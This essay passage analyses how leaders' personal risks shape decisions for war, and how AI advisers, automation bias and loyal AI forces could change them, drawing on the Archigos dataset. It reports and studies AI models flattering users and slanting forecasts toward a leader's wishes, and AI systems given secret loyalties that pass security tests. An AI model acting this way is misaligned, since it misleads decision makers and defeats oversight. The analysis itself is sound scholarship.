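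Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, wants war planners to use AI to estimate how an enemy would react. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) imagines asking a model about a conventional strike on a Chinese naval base on Hainan island. The model might give a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this as one input and make the decision themselves. Peters thinks it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it predicts such reactions better than people do. That condition is hard to check because no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war, so there is no record to test the 10 per cent estimate against.

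All three proposals address errors of judgment. A calm and well-informed adviser could help a leader who has misread the enemy or forgotten an option. But the endangered leader in the calculation has made no such error, and better information would not reduce that leader's private gain from war.

Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, go further in an essay that is mostly about the speed of battle. They argue that people who have to approve an AI system's recommendations at machine speed will start to approve them in batches, defer to the system or change its settings without permission. They suggest that an AI system designed to be sensitive to human risk, and allowed to decide, might make more compassionate choices than a person using AI only for support. They cite a hiring experiment in which people judged applicants to be less human, and less capable of complex thoughts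 and emotions, when they believed an algorithm had selected them. If officers react to lists of targets in the same way, human approval would add less compassion than its defenders expect. But choosing between job applicants is very different from choosing whom to bomb. Hill and Gerras's proposal also depends on designers who put human safety ahead of speed.

### An adviser that takes the leader's side

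The strongest reason to doubt that an adviser with no stake of its own would be neutral is that it has to work for somebody. If the leader writes its instructions, it can serve the leader's private interest. Suppose the endangered leader tells it to rank options by how likely they are to keep the government in power. It would add the +1.6 to the country's −1, as the leader does, and recommend the war without any arithmetic error or malfunction. The leader could get much the same result less openly by asking only for plans that promise a visible success before the next election.

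An adviser may also lean towards the leader without any such instruction. Companies train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's standard model at the time, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed poor ideas. The company concluded that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the safeguards against this. The episode also supports Vold's case for continual monitoring, since a routine update changed the advice millions of people were getting.

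Those users were members of the public asking everyday questions, and there is little direct evidence on flattery in decisions about war. Models from the same families have nevertheless reached defence ministries. Erskine and Miller report that in November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services agreed to supply Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies. Scale AI adapted Meta's Llama 3 for military planners and decision makers. Erskine and Miller worry that officials will mistake fluent text for considered judgment and defer to it more readily. Flattery would make this worse, because officials who see their own hunches repeated in confident prose may take them for independent confirmation. Developers can test for flattery and train against it, so a military system need not flatter as much as GPT-4o did.

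Even a slight bias in the adviser's estimate could change the decision. Suppose the endangered leader needs the approval of a cabinet that cares only about the country. With the values used above, the cabinet should refuse any war with less than a 55 per cent chance of victory. If the unbiased estimate is 50 per cent, but the adviser has learned from the leader's questions which answer the leader wants and raises its estimate to 56, the cabinet approves the war. Nobody could detect an error of six percentage points from the result of a single war. If the leader dreaded war, an adviser with the same habit would lower its estimate, and the cabinet might reject a war that was worth fighting. In both cases, the leader's private stake would again influence the decision, through a forecast that looks impartial.

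A human adviser who flatters the leader has the same effect, and governments have always had plenty of them. But a cabinet usually hears from several people with different loyalties, some of whom may dislike the leader. If one AI system prepares the estimates for the president, the generals and the foreign ministry, all three could receive estimates with the same slant and take their agreement as a sign that the estimates are right. Using separate systems, with instructions written by officials the leader cannot dismiss, would reduce that danger. Leaders who expect to lose power would have the most to lose from this arrangement, and they could often block it.

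## The view that the stake stays with human leaders but AI changes its hold

Many writers on AI and war expect presidents and prime ministers to keep deciding whether to fight, and to keep risking office, liberty or life when they do. On this view, the person deciding will rarely have nothing to lose. AI matters because it could change how likely leaders are to suffer for a failed war, or how likely they think this is. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that AI will mainly affect how people think about escalation, risk and bargaining, rather than make launch decisions itself.

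### Why leaders would keep the launch decision

Singer (2026), who writes on military technology, gives several reasons in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* to think that no government will let a machine launch nuclear weapons. It is very hard to stop an enemy from manipulating a system's inputs, and there is no data from a nuclear war to train a system on. American law and the understanding between Biden and Xi are also obstacles. But technology and laws can change, so Singer relies mostly on a political argument.

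Political leaders are usually confident in their own judgment, and Singer doubts that one would defer to AI even on a Supreme Court nomination. Biden and Xi could easily rule out automated launch because neither would have considered it. A president who proposed it would face a public in which only 3 per cent think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". Authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share such power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch. Singer adds that a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions, though a military might not advertise such a project.

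Cold War leaders gave up some control when they feared that an enemy would kill them before they could respond. President Dwight Eisenhower authorized certain commanders to use nuclear weapons if an emergency left no time to reach him. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass launch authority to officers in a protected bunker if a strike destroyed the leadership. Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version, but the one that entered service left the launch decision to the officers. Neither case contradicts Singer's claim about machines, but both show that self-confident leaders will delegate a launch to other people if they are frightened enough.

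### Reliance on advice

Singer says much less about AI's advice, denying in one sentence that leaders would "blindly follow its advice contrary to their own judgment". But a leader can depend heavily on AI without going against their own judgment, because the advice may have formed that judgment. If software has sorted the intelligence, estimated the enemy's intentions and ranked the options, a confident president may pick the top one and sincerely believe the choice was their own.

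Singer's other reasons don't help much here either, since the rules barely cover advice and voters can't punish a president for relying on software they don't know about. Singer also warns that new hypersonic weapons could cut the time for a nuclear decision from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than ten, and that leaders in a hurry tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. If an AI system can produce an option before the advisers have finished reading the warning, leaders will often hear its option first.

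### Responsibility and false certainty

The political theorist Toni Erskine describes two ways AI advice could weaken restraint while a human still decides. Misplaced responsibility is the mistaken belief that leaders who rely on AI no longer have to answer for the decision themselves. Predicted permissibility is the risk that a forecast will make an uncertain judgment look certain, so that leaders treat the forecast as proof that a war is morally and legally permissible.

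Suppose a system reports an 85 per cent chance that a neighbouring state will attack within ten days. With only the usual intelligence reports, a prime minister would know that striking first was a choice, and might telephone the neighbour's leader before making it. Given the forecast, the same prime minister may feel that there is no choice left, and order the strike without calling. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, calls the algorithm in such a case of misplaced responsibility a "synthetic scapegoat", because the leader keeps all the authority but feels less of the burden. Chew and Hemrajani (2025), in *Will AI Enhance Decision-Making in the Use of Nuclear Weapons?*, the RSIS commentary quoted earlier, expect, without offering data, that anyone with the task of launching a nuclear weapon will feel less pressure if AI supports the decision, which would make a launch more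 likely.

Predicted permissibility could affect the same cabinet differently. Those who think international law ever allows a state to strike first generally require that the enemy's attack be imminent. Human analysts might have told ministers that the neighbour's troop movements could mean an exercise, a bluff or an invasion, and the ministers might have waited another day while they argued over which it was. If an AI instead gives them a single figure, an 85 per cent probability of invasion, they may conclude that the attack is imminent and the legal question settled.

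A figure like that may deserve little trust. Raven Sentry, which American special forces tried out in Afghanistan, reportedly predicted Taliban attacks with 70 per cent accuracy. The Taliban attacked often enough for users to check its predictions, but states invade each other too rarely for such a test. A forecast can also help keep the peace, since an estimated 15 per cent chance of attack might calm a cabinet that was about to panic.

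Renic fears that AI will encourage leaders to rely on whatever can be counted, as American officials did in Vietnam. Those officials measured progress by counting enemy dead, used statistics that were often inaccurate or irrelevant, and underestimated how long the North Vietnamese and the Vietcong would keep fighting. Renic also warns of action bias, an irrational preference for doing something over doing nothing, which he illustrates with goalkeepers who dive for a penalty when they could stand still. A system that ranked five military responses to a provocation would reinforce this bias if it left out the option of waiting.

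Vietnam also shows that leaders can make this mistake without AI and with much at stake. The war helped end Lyndon Johnson's presidency, but the prospect of losing office did not make him or his officials distrust their figures in time.

### Learning from a bad war

Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis describe a slower danger they call institutional atrophy. States can learn from a bad war by examining how they decided to fight it and changing their procedures. Erskine and Davis's example is the British inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It reported in 2016 that Britain had gone to war before exhausting the peaceful alternatives and that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat. Officials then reviewed how information and advice reached ministers.

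Erskine and Davis expect governments to lose some of this ability as their ministries use more AI. Investigators may be unable to explain why a model gave a particular answer. Departments may stop checking its output because the checks seem redundant. Models trained on past records may also favour what states have done before, making new approaches harder to see.

If the prime minister's strike turned out to be a mistake because the neighbour's army had only been on exercise, an inquiry could establish that ministers relied on the 85 per cent forecast. But it might never discover what produced the figure, and the analysts who once offered competing readings might have left years before. The next cabinet would receive forecasts under the same procedures and could make the same mistake.

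Filler is more hopeful about inquiries. Human decisions under stress have always been hard to reconstruct, but an AI system can keep a detailed record of the information it considered and the options it rejected. The record might not explain the forecast, but it could show what the prime minister saw and for how long, which is often what an inquiry needs to hold someone to account. Whether atrophy sets in would then depend partly on whether governments keep these records and retain staff to read them. Erskine and Davis present their argument as preliminary and for others to test.

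### Whether AI takes the blame

Leaders who feel less responsible may still face as much personal risk. If voters, courts and rivals blame them as much as before, AI has changed only the leaders' sense of that risk.

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested whether advice from an algorithm protects an official from blame. They told Americans about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian in another crash. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others the judge followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. In the first two samples, which had 2,765 people in total, following the algorithm raised the judge's blame by about 9 points on a 100-point scale compared with deciding alone, and rejecting it raised the blame by about 6. These effects are small, and a third sample showed no significant difference. People also blamed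 the algorithm, but they did not blame the judge any less for it. Some seemed to think that a judge who followed the algorithm had failed in the duty to use personal judgment.

The result changes when the machine does more than advise. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans, about drone strikes that killed civilians by mistake. People blamed the drone's operator less as the drone became more autonomous. If the public treated leaders the same way, a leader could escape some blame by delegating, which would weaken Singer's claim that delegating does a leader serious political harm. But an operator carries out a policy that someone else chose, and voters may not excuse the leader who chose it.

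Officials may also expect more protection from blame than they would get. Ozer and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail hearings in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made judges about 50 per cent more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that judges expect the recommendation to reduce their share of the blame if the decision turns out badly. If that is right, real judges expect a protection that the survey experiments did not find.

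A leader who made the same mistake about a war would be less cautious and no safer. The model used earlier assumed that defeat always brings punishment. Let r be the chance that it does, so that the leader's private term becomes

K(q − r(1 − p))

With r = 1, the secure leader's term is still −1.2, enough to prevent a war worth +1 to the country. Now suppose the leader believes that pointing to the AI's advice would halve the risk of punishment after a defeat. With r = 0.5, the term shrinks to −0.4, the leader's total rises to +0.6, and the leader fights. If the public behaves like Ozer and colleagues' respondents, r is still 1, so the leader has underestimated the risk of punishment and finds out only after losing.

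There is no direct evidence on decisions to start wars. These experiments concern a judge and drone operators, and they measure the opinions of people who have lost nothing. A public that has lost a war may look harder for someone to blame, and a general with troops in the capital can remove a leader without consulting the public.

### Whether officers defer to the machine

Critics of military AI often assume that people will approve whatever it recommends. Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine "automation bias". The opposite, "algorithm aversion", is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested for both in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and in 702 members of the public from nine countries who were similar to the cadets in age and education. Each person had a few seconds to classify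 an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Most then received advice and could change their answer. The advice was randomly assigned to come from an AI or a human analyst, and to be right or wrong.

In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those figures include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. Both groups declined to switch to correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, though Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some people may simply have been confident in their first answer. Cadets did better in practice rounds and knew more about AI, but they still switched to wrong answers less often than the public after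 statistical adjustment for both.

Less reassuringly, cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers told them that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they said it was still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random whatever the label, so the cadets were responding to an assurance unrelated to its accuracy, although Kahn and colleagues take the difference as a sign of well-placed trust. Ministers would be in a similar position if a supplier described its forecasting system as thoroughly tested.

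Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross imitated a real military system more closely in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They rebuilt the interface of a decision-support system for choosing targets and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would do heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias.

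This is hard to reconcile with press reports from Gaza that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by an AI system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think those early reports were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Participants in an experiment may also take more care than tired officers with hundreds of targets to review. If commanders order their staff to trust a system more than it deserves, testing individual officers for bias will not reveal the problem.

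National leaders' decisions are less like those in these experiments. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in strategic decisions. Their trust depended on a system's technical design, how it would be used and how it would be overseen. This is the nearest study to a decision for war, but it measured what officers said about imagined systems rather than whether they followed bad advice. A president also can't check a forecast of an enemy's intentions the way a cadet can compare a wing with a picture, and so must rely more on the system's reputation.

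### Soldiers who cannot refuse

AI could also change a leader's real exposure to punishment by replacing the people who might inflict it. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes this danger. Seizing power, or keeping it illegally, has until now required many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems loyal to one leader could do their work, a handful of people, or even one, could take control of a state. The report argues that this could happen even in established democracies.

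Their subject is the seizure of power, but people who can refuse orders also limit what a leader can do in war. In late October 1918, German admirals ordered the fleet out for a last battle with the British, although their government was already seeking an armistice. Sailors refused, and their mutiny spread from the port of Kiel across the country. Within two weeks the Kaiser had lost his throne. Automated ships would have sailed, and an automated garrison in Berlin might have kept him in power.

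No state has an army like that, but some are trying to reduce the number of people between the ruler and the weapon. Singer finds that China's military plans to use AI so that Beijing can direct operations centrally. He treats this as evidence that Chinese leaders will not delegate to machines. Central control would also leave fewer local commanders free to delay or question an order.

A leader who expects to be overthrown has a reason to gamble on war, and loyal AI guards would remove it. In the earlier calculation, the endangered leader started a war worth −1 to the country because the leader's private term was +1.6. If AI guards cut the risks of punishment in peacetime and after defeat to a fifth of their earlier levels, the private term falls to +0.32 and the leader's total to −0.68, so the leader does not start the war.

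The same guards would make a secure leader less cautious. That leader's private term shrinks from −1.2 to −0.24, so the leader now starts a war with a 60 per cent chance of victory that fear had prevented. The secure leader's threshold for war falls from about 61 per cent to 56, and the endangered leader's rises from 47.5 per cent to 53. Both move towards the 55 per cent threshold of a decider with no personal stake. A human ruler who could not be removed would therefore behave much like the machine that worries holders of the first view, except that the ruler could still want glory or territory.

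AI might lower one of the two risks without lowering the other. If AI guards could defeat every plot at home but not stop a foreign army, a ruler would be safe in peacetime and have a strong reason to avoid a war that could end in conquest. The incentive could reverse if a leader needed a war to justify deploying the guards. With a 90 per cent risk of punishment in peacetime but only a 20 per cent risk after defeat, the endangered leader's private term doubles to +3.2, and war becomes a way to obtain protection. Elected leaders would still have to fear voters unless they used such systems to stop holding fair elections.

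The period when the new force is being built could be especially dangerous, because generals who saw their replacements coming would have a reason to act before it was ready. The leader's risk of overthrow might therefore rise before it fell, and so might the temptation to gamble on a war. Even a finished force might not be loyal to the ruler. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that the people who build AI systems could give them secret loyalties that pass security tests. Even with no soldiers to fear, a ruler might then have to fear that an engineer or a security chief would use a lost war as the occasion to take over.

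## What happens to leaders who lose wars, and how it shapes their choices

The earlier examples of a secure leader and an endangered leader used invented risks of punishment. Since the 1990s, political scientists have gathered records of how real leaders lost office and what happened to them afterward. These records show how often leaders who are removed from office also lose their liberty or their lives. Researchers have used them to test whether leaders in danger start fewer wars or more.

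### The Archigos dataset

The best-known record of national leaders is Archigos. *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, 2009) lists the leaders of 188 countries between 1875 and 2004, with 3,025 spells in power. It counts the person who actually ruled, even if someone else held the title. Rafael Trujillo gave up the presidency of the Dominican Republic from 1938 to 1942 but kept running the country, so he counts as its leader for those years. The dataset's home page, *Archigos. A Data Base on Leaders 1875*, has a later version that runs to the end of 2015. *Codebook* (Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer dataset on leaders' survival that goes back to 1789.

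Goemans and colleagues recorded how each leader gained and lost power. An exit counts as regular if the leader loses an election, reaches a term limit or retires. Coups, revolts and assassinations count as irregular exits, and a successful invasion counts as removal by another state. If a foreign government only helped local forces, as the United States did against Iran's Mohammad Mosaddegh in 1953, the exit counts as domestic.

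They also recorded the worst punishment the leader suffered within a year of leaving. House arrest counts as prison, and shelter in a foreign embassy counts as exile. They chose the one-year limit to plausibly connect the punishment with what the leader had done in office, but it leaves out some later punishments. Saddam Hussein lost power in April 2003 and American soldiers captured him that December, but the Iraqi authorities did not hang him until three years later, so his recorded punishment is prison.

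| How the leader lost office | Leaders | No punishment | Exile | Prison | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular removal | 1,893 | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Forced out by domestic opponents | 567 | 19% | 43% | 18% | 20% |
| Deposed by another state | 72 | 22% | 54% | 22% | 1% |

Forcible removals (the last two rows of the table) make up about a quarter of the departures, and four out of five of them led to punishment.

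A prime minister in a settled democracy risks little more than losing the job. Wim Kok resigned as Dutch prime minister over his country's part in the failure to prevent the Srebrenica massacre in Bosnia, and later took well-paid seats on company boards. In Haiti, by contrast, 64 per cent of former leaders were punished. In 1915 a mob dragged one president out of the French legation and tore him to pieces.

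That death was unusual in one respect, because soldiers have been a much greater danger to rulers than crowds. Archigos gives details for 501 leaders who lost office irregularly or to a foreign state after 1918. Their own militaries removed 256 of them without foreign help, while popular protest removed 31.

The figures also help to show how many real leaders resemble the endangered leader, who had an even chance of victory and preferred war once the risk of punishment in peacetime passed 75 per cent. Suppose a leader is certain to lose office soon, and let f be the chance that the removal will be forcible. At the average rates in the table, the leader's risk of punishment is

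q = 0.07(1 − f) + 0.80f

This passes 75 per cent only when f is above about 93 per cent, and few leaders can be that sure of a coup. But the 75 per cent threshold applies only if defeat always brings punishment. If defeat brings it half the time, the same leader prefers war once q passes 50 per cent, which requires an f above about 59 per cent. Many more leaders could be in that position, so how often defeated leaders are punished matters a good deal.

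### Separating the two risks

Most leaders in Archigos did not lose office because of a war, so researchers have to separate the effect of war from everything else that endangers a ruler. They can miss that effect if they count every loss of office alike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in an ordinary year a leader has a 20 per cent chance of regular removal and a 4 per cent chance of forcible removal. After a lost war, the government postpones an election and the army grows restless, so the chances become 16 and 8 per cent. The total is still 24 per cent, so the defeat seems to have made no difference. But if each kind of removal leads to exile, prison or death as often as it does on average in Archigos, the leader's yearly risk of those outcomes has risen from 4.6 to 7.5 per cent.

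Leaders can lose office regularly or by force, so Chiozza and Goemans, in *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), use a competing-risks model, which medical researchers use when patients may die of more than one disease. The clock starts when a leader takes office. If the leader loses an election after five years, the analysis of forcible removal drops the leader at that point, because all anyone knows is that no coup succeeded in those five years. The analysis of regular removal treats a leader who falls to a coup in the same way.

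For each kind of removal, the model estimates a hazard, which is the leader's risk of removal at a given moment after having survived in office until then:

hazard = h₀(t) × α × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline risk after time t in office. Each x describes part of the leader's situation, such as whether they have lost a war, and its β measures how much that affects the risk. A β of 0.7 would double the risk. The factor α is specific to each country, and is above 1 where rulers fall unusually often for reasons not captured by the other variables. Including α makes it less likely that risk that was already there will be attributed to wars.

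Chiozza and Goemans analyze victories, defeats and draws separately, in both wars and lesser crises. They also distinguish between leaders who challenged another state, those whose state was the target, and those who inherited a conflict from a predecessor.

The method assumes that the two risks are independent, but they may not be, since a president who hears of a plot can avoid a coup by resigning first. Chiozza and Goemans ran two kinds of statistical test for this and were satisfied with the results. Neither kind found a problem for all leaders together. When they divided the leaders into groups, they reported "a handful" of failures, but one of the tests, the Small–Hsiao test, rejected independence in 25 of the 64 checks in their table, including every check for democracies and for rich countries. That test splits the data at random, so its results are unstable, and forcible removals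 are rare in such countries. Estimates of the risk of forcible removal are therefore less trustworthy for democratic leaders than for leaders as a whole.

### Whether defeat costs leaders their office

*War and the Survival of Political Leaders* (1995), an influential early study by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Randolph Siverson, found that leaders who take their countries into war risk losing office. It examined leaders whose states fought wars between 1816 and 1975. Defeat and heavy casualties shortened leaders' time in office in every type of regime, though long experience in power protected authoritarian rulers more than democratic ones. Democratic leaders tended to choose wars with less risk of defeat, as one would expect if fear of losing office made them careful.

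Chiozza and Goemans reached a different result in *International Conflict and the Tenure of Leaders* (2004). They included leaders who stayed at peace as a baseline for how long leaders usually last. The outcome of a war made little difference to how long democratic leaders stayed in office, but defeat was considerably more dangerous for autocrats. One reason may be that democratic leaders are insecure whatever they do. British voters removed Winston Churchill in July 1945, two months after victory in Europe, and American voters removed George H. W. Bush the year after the Gulf War.

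Sarah Croco thought such studies mixed leaders whom the public would judge very differently. In *The Decider's Dilemma* (2011), she calls leaders culpable if they were in power when the war began, or if they took over during it and had a political connection to a culpable predecessor. By this definition, Lyndon Johnson was culpable for America's escalation in Vietnam, but Richard Nixon, who came from the other party, was not. Croco found that domestic audiences punished leaders for losing only if they were culpable.

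She also found that culpable leaders got better results from their wars. She argues that they hold out for a good settlement because they have more to lose from a bad one. Part of the difference could also come from which wars they fight, since a leader who starts a war usually picks one that looks winnable, while a successor may take over one that is already going badly.

A successor from the opposition has a smaller stake in the outcome than the leader who started the war and, on Croco's account, can accept defeat at less personal risk. But such a leader won't necessarily end the war quickly. Nixon kept American forces fighting in Vietnam for another four years, partly because he was concerned about the country's credibility, which would have mattered to him even if he had felt safe in office.

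Punishment also requires someone able to inflict it. Croco and Jessica Weeks argued in 2016 that a lost war endangers a leader who is both responsible for it and vulnerable to removal at home. Saddam was plainly responsible for the war he lost in 1991, but he had spent years killing or dismissing anyone who might have overthrown him. Looking only at whether a regime is democratic misses this difference between dictators who answer to a party or an army and those who answer to nobody.

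### Which leaders start conflicts

All these studies are about what war does to leaders. In their book, Chiozza and Goemans also examined whether the danger of removal affects the decision to fight. They used each leader's circumstances to estimate the risk of regular and of forcible removal, and then checked whether leaders at higher risk started more conflicts. Their data cover more than 80 years of crises and wars.

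Leaders who were more likely to lose office by regular means started fewer conflicts, while those more likely to be removed by force started more.

Chiozza and Goemans explain this by what each leader could gain or lose. A president who expects to lose an election can look forward to a safe retirement and has little to gain from a war, since even a victory may not win the election. A ruler who expects a coup may gain a great deal from one. A victory might keep the ruler in power, which is the gamble for resurrection, but war also gives the ruler a reason to arrest opponents and send regiments whose loyalty is in doubt to the frontier. It can also destroy a neighbouring government that shelters the ruler's enemies.

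They looked for these motives in Central America between 1848 and 1918. Exiled politicians there often gathered men and weapons in a neighbouring country with its president's help, then returned to seize power, so a ruler could defend himself by attacking that neighbour. Attacking was also dangerous for the ruler. Justo Rufino Barrios of Guatemala died in battle in 1885 after invading El Salvador in an attempt to unite the region by force.

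These findings only partly support the view that whoever decides on war should be in personal danger. The milder threat of losing office was associated with restraint, while the threat of exile, prison or death was associated with more conflict. The effect of replacing a leader with a decider who has no personal stake would therefore depend on the country. It would remove a restraint in the United States, where a president risks losing office by regular means, but would remove a motive for war in a country where the president fears the army.

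The pattern could also be explained by institutions rather than the personal stake. Countries whose leaders leave by regular means tend to have courts, legislatures that can refuse money for a war, and newspapers that can question it. If those institutions hold leaders back, a government that kept them but used an adviser with no personal stake would lose less restraint than the result suggests. Chiozza and Goemans's separate estimates for autocracies, mixed regimes, and parliamentary and presidential democracies help separate the two explanations, since each compares leaders under broadly similar institutions. But the test of independence often failed in these smaller groups.

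### How much leaders will concede

Debs and Goemans argue in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010) that leaders concede less to avoid a war when the outcome of the dispute strongly affects their hold on office, and when losing office would be terrible for them.

A simplified calculation shows why. Two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and one leader expects to win half of it on average by fighting, at a cost of 10. A decider who cared only about the country would accept any settlement worth at least 40. Now suppose that each unit of territory also makes the leader safer in office, and let m be the value of that safety to the leader. It is high if the generals will judge the leader by the result and kill the leader if they are disappointed. A share x of the territory is then worth (1 + m)x to the leader, while the cost of war is still 10. The leader therefore accepts a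 settlement only if

x ≥ 50 − 10/(1 + m)

The leader demands 45 when m = 1 and 48 when m = 4. The two sides can still settle if they agree on the odds, but they have less room for compromise, so a smaller misjudgment is enough to cause a war. The calculation assumes that generals and voters care about territory and ignore what the war cost. If they also blamed the leader for the cost, the leader would have more reason to settle.

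Debs and Goemans report that the outcome of a war has relatively little effect on how long democratic leaders stay in office, and that these leaders fare relatively well after losing it. Both facts make m small. Debs and Goemans suggest that this helps explain why democracies seldom fight one another, and they find that their theory also predicts which kinds of dictatorship get into more wars.

Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson think democratic leaders are careful because they could lose office after a defeat, while Debs and Goemans think democratic leaders can compromise because they have so little to fear. If Debs and Goemans are right, a decider with no stake would be the easiest to bargain with, since m would be zero. The two explanations can both be partly true, because one is about which wars leaders choose to start and the other is about what they will give up to avoid one.

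### Reputation

Leaders also risk their reputations, and the risk depends on what people already think of them. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested this in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), a survey experiment in which Americans judged a hypothetical president's policy towards a rival. A president with a hawkish reputation lost less approval for making a conciliatory move than a dovish one did. Doves who want peace may therefore have more reason than hawks to avoid looking soft. But losing approval is much less serious than prison or death, and the participants knew that no real peace depended on their answers.

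Leaders may also treat an agreement as a personal commitment. Goemans and colleagues reexamined 122 crises in which a state renewed an earlier challenge. When the challenging state still had the same leader, that leader refused to give way in 72 per cent of crises if the previous crisis had not been followed by a settlement, but in 41 per cent if it had. Under a new leader, the figures were 53 and 43 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Concern for reputation could explain this pattern, because going back on one's own agreement looks worse than abandoning a predecessor's. But the leaders who signed a settlement may have liked its terms, and Goemans and colleagues think new challengers often act because they are dissatisfied with what their predecessors achieved.

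### Exile and prosecution

Exile accounts for 376 of the 648 punishments in Archigos, but it is also a way for a ruler to escape something worse. Idi Amin sent Ugandan troops into Tanzania in 1978, lost power to the Tanzanian army the next year, and died in Saudi Arabia in 2003 without standing trial. A ruler who can count on safe exile has less reason to fight to the end.

Daniel Krcmaric argues in *The Justice Dilemma* (2020) that rulers who have committed atrocities can no longer count on safe exile. He dates the change to 1998, when British police arrested Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet in London. Since then, leaders responsible for atrocities have become much less likely to flee abroad, while exile has remained an option for other fallen leaders. Charles Taylor of Liberia took asylum in Nigeria in 2003, but Nigeria gave him up three years later, and an international court sentenced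 him to 50 years in prison.

Krcmaric finds that without this escape route, leaders who have already committed atrocities fight longer civil wars because they have nowhere safe to go, but the prospect of prosecution deters some leaders from committing atrocities at all. Harsher punishment had similarly mixed effects on the secure and endangered leaders in the earlier calculation. But Krcmaric's evidence on fighting comes from civil wars, and a ruler deciding whether to attack another country may have better ways out.

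Archigos follows leaders for only a year after they leave office, so it cannot show how safe exile is. *Life after exile*, by Hidaka, Yukawa and Kubota, presents a dataset that tracks the long-term fate of leaders who went into exile after political upheaval. Researchers could use such data to check whether rulers' fear of ending up like Taylor is realistic.

Nicolás Maduro's last weeks in power suggest that some rulers do think this way. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Maduro had told Trump he was willing to leave Venezuela if he and his family received a full amnesty, including an end to his case at the International Criminal Court. They did not reach a deal. On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Maduro in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug-trafficking charges.

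### Leaders removed by foreign force

The attack on Iran killed Khamenei eight weeks after Maduro's capture. Maduro's fate was fairly ordinary among the 72 leaders in the Archigos data who were deposed by another state, 16 of whom went to prison. Khamenei's was very rare, since only one of the 72 died within a year. The attackers also reached both men without first conquering their countries, whereas the standard case of removal by another state in Archigos is a successful invasion.

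These two cases show little about whether starting a war is dangerous for a leader, because others launched the attacks that removed both men. They might still influence other rulers. A ruler who believes that a stronger state will strike only in response to aggression now has a vivid reason to avoid aggression. But a ruler who believes that the strike may come anyway sees a higher risk in peacetime as well as in war. If both risks rise by the same amount, the private term in the earlier calculation does not change, and the added danger does not discourage war. It might even encourage the ruler to seek nuclear weapons as protection.

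Killing a leader doesn't necessarily end the war either. Iran was still striking American forces nine months after Khamenei's death, so killing him had not frightened his successors into stopping.

### Weak points in the evidence

The Correlates of War project, a long-running academic count, lists only 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, and very few defeated leaders are left in each group once researchers divide them by regime and responsibility. Chiozza and Goemans get more cases by including international crises, which are much more common. Losing a crisis usually does a leader less harm than losing a war, so they estimate the two separately.

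No dataset records what leaders feared, so researchers estimate the danger from observable conditions and assume, sometimes wrongly, that the leader had some sense of it. In December 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu left Romania for a visit to Iran while a revolt was spreading, and within a week he had been overthrown and was dead. Other rulers see plots that do not exist. Case studies such as Chiozza and Goemans's work on Central America can help, because historians may know what a particular president worried about, but case studies cannot cover thousands of leaders.

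Because leaders can choose whether to start a war, any study of how wars end also leaves out the wars that fear of punishment prevented. If a leader avoids a war out of that fear, and the war would probably have ended in defeat, no defeat is recorded and the punishment looks less important than it was. Chiozza and Goemans separate challengers from targets and inheritors, so they can at least compare leaders who chose a conflict with leaders who had it forced on them. Studies of who starts conflicts can capture deterrence better, since they include leaders who stayed at peace.

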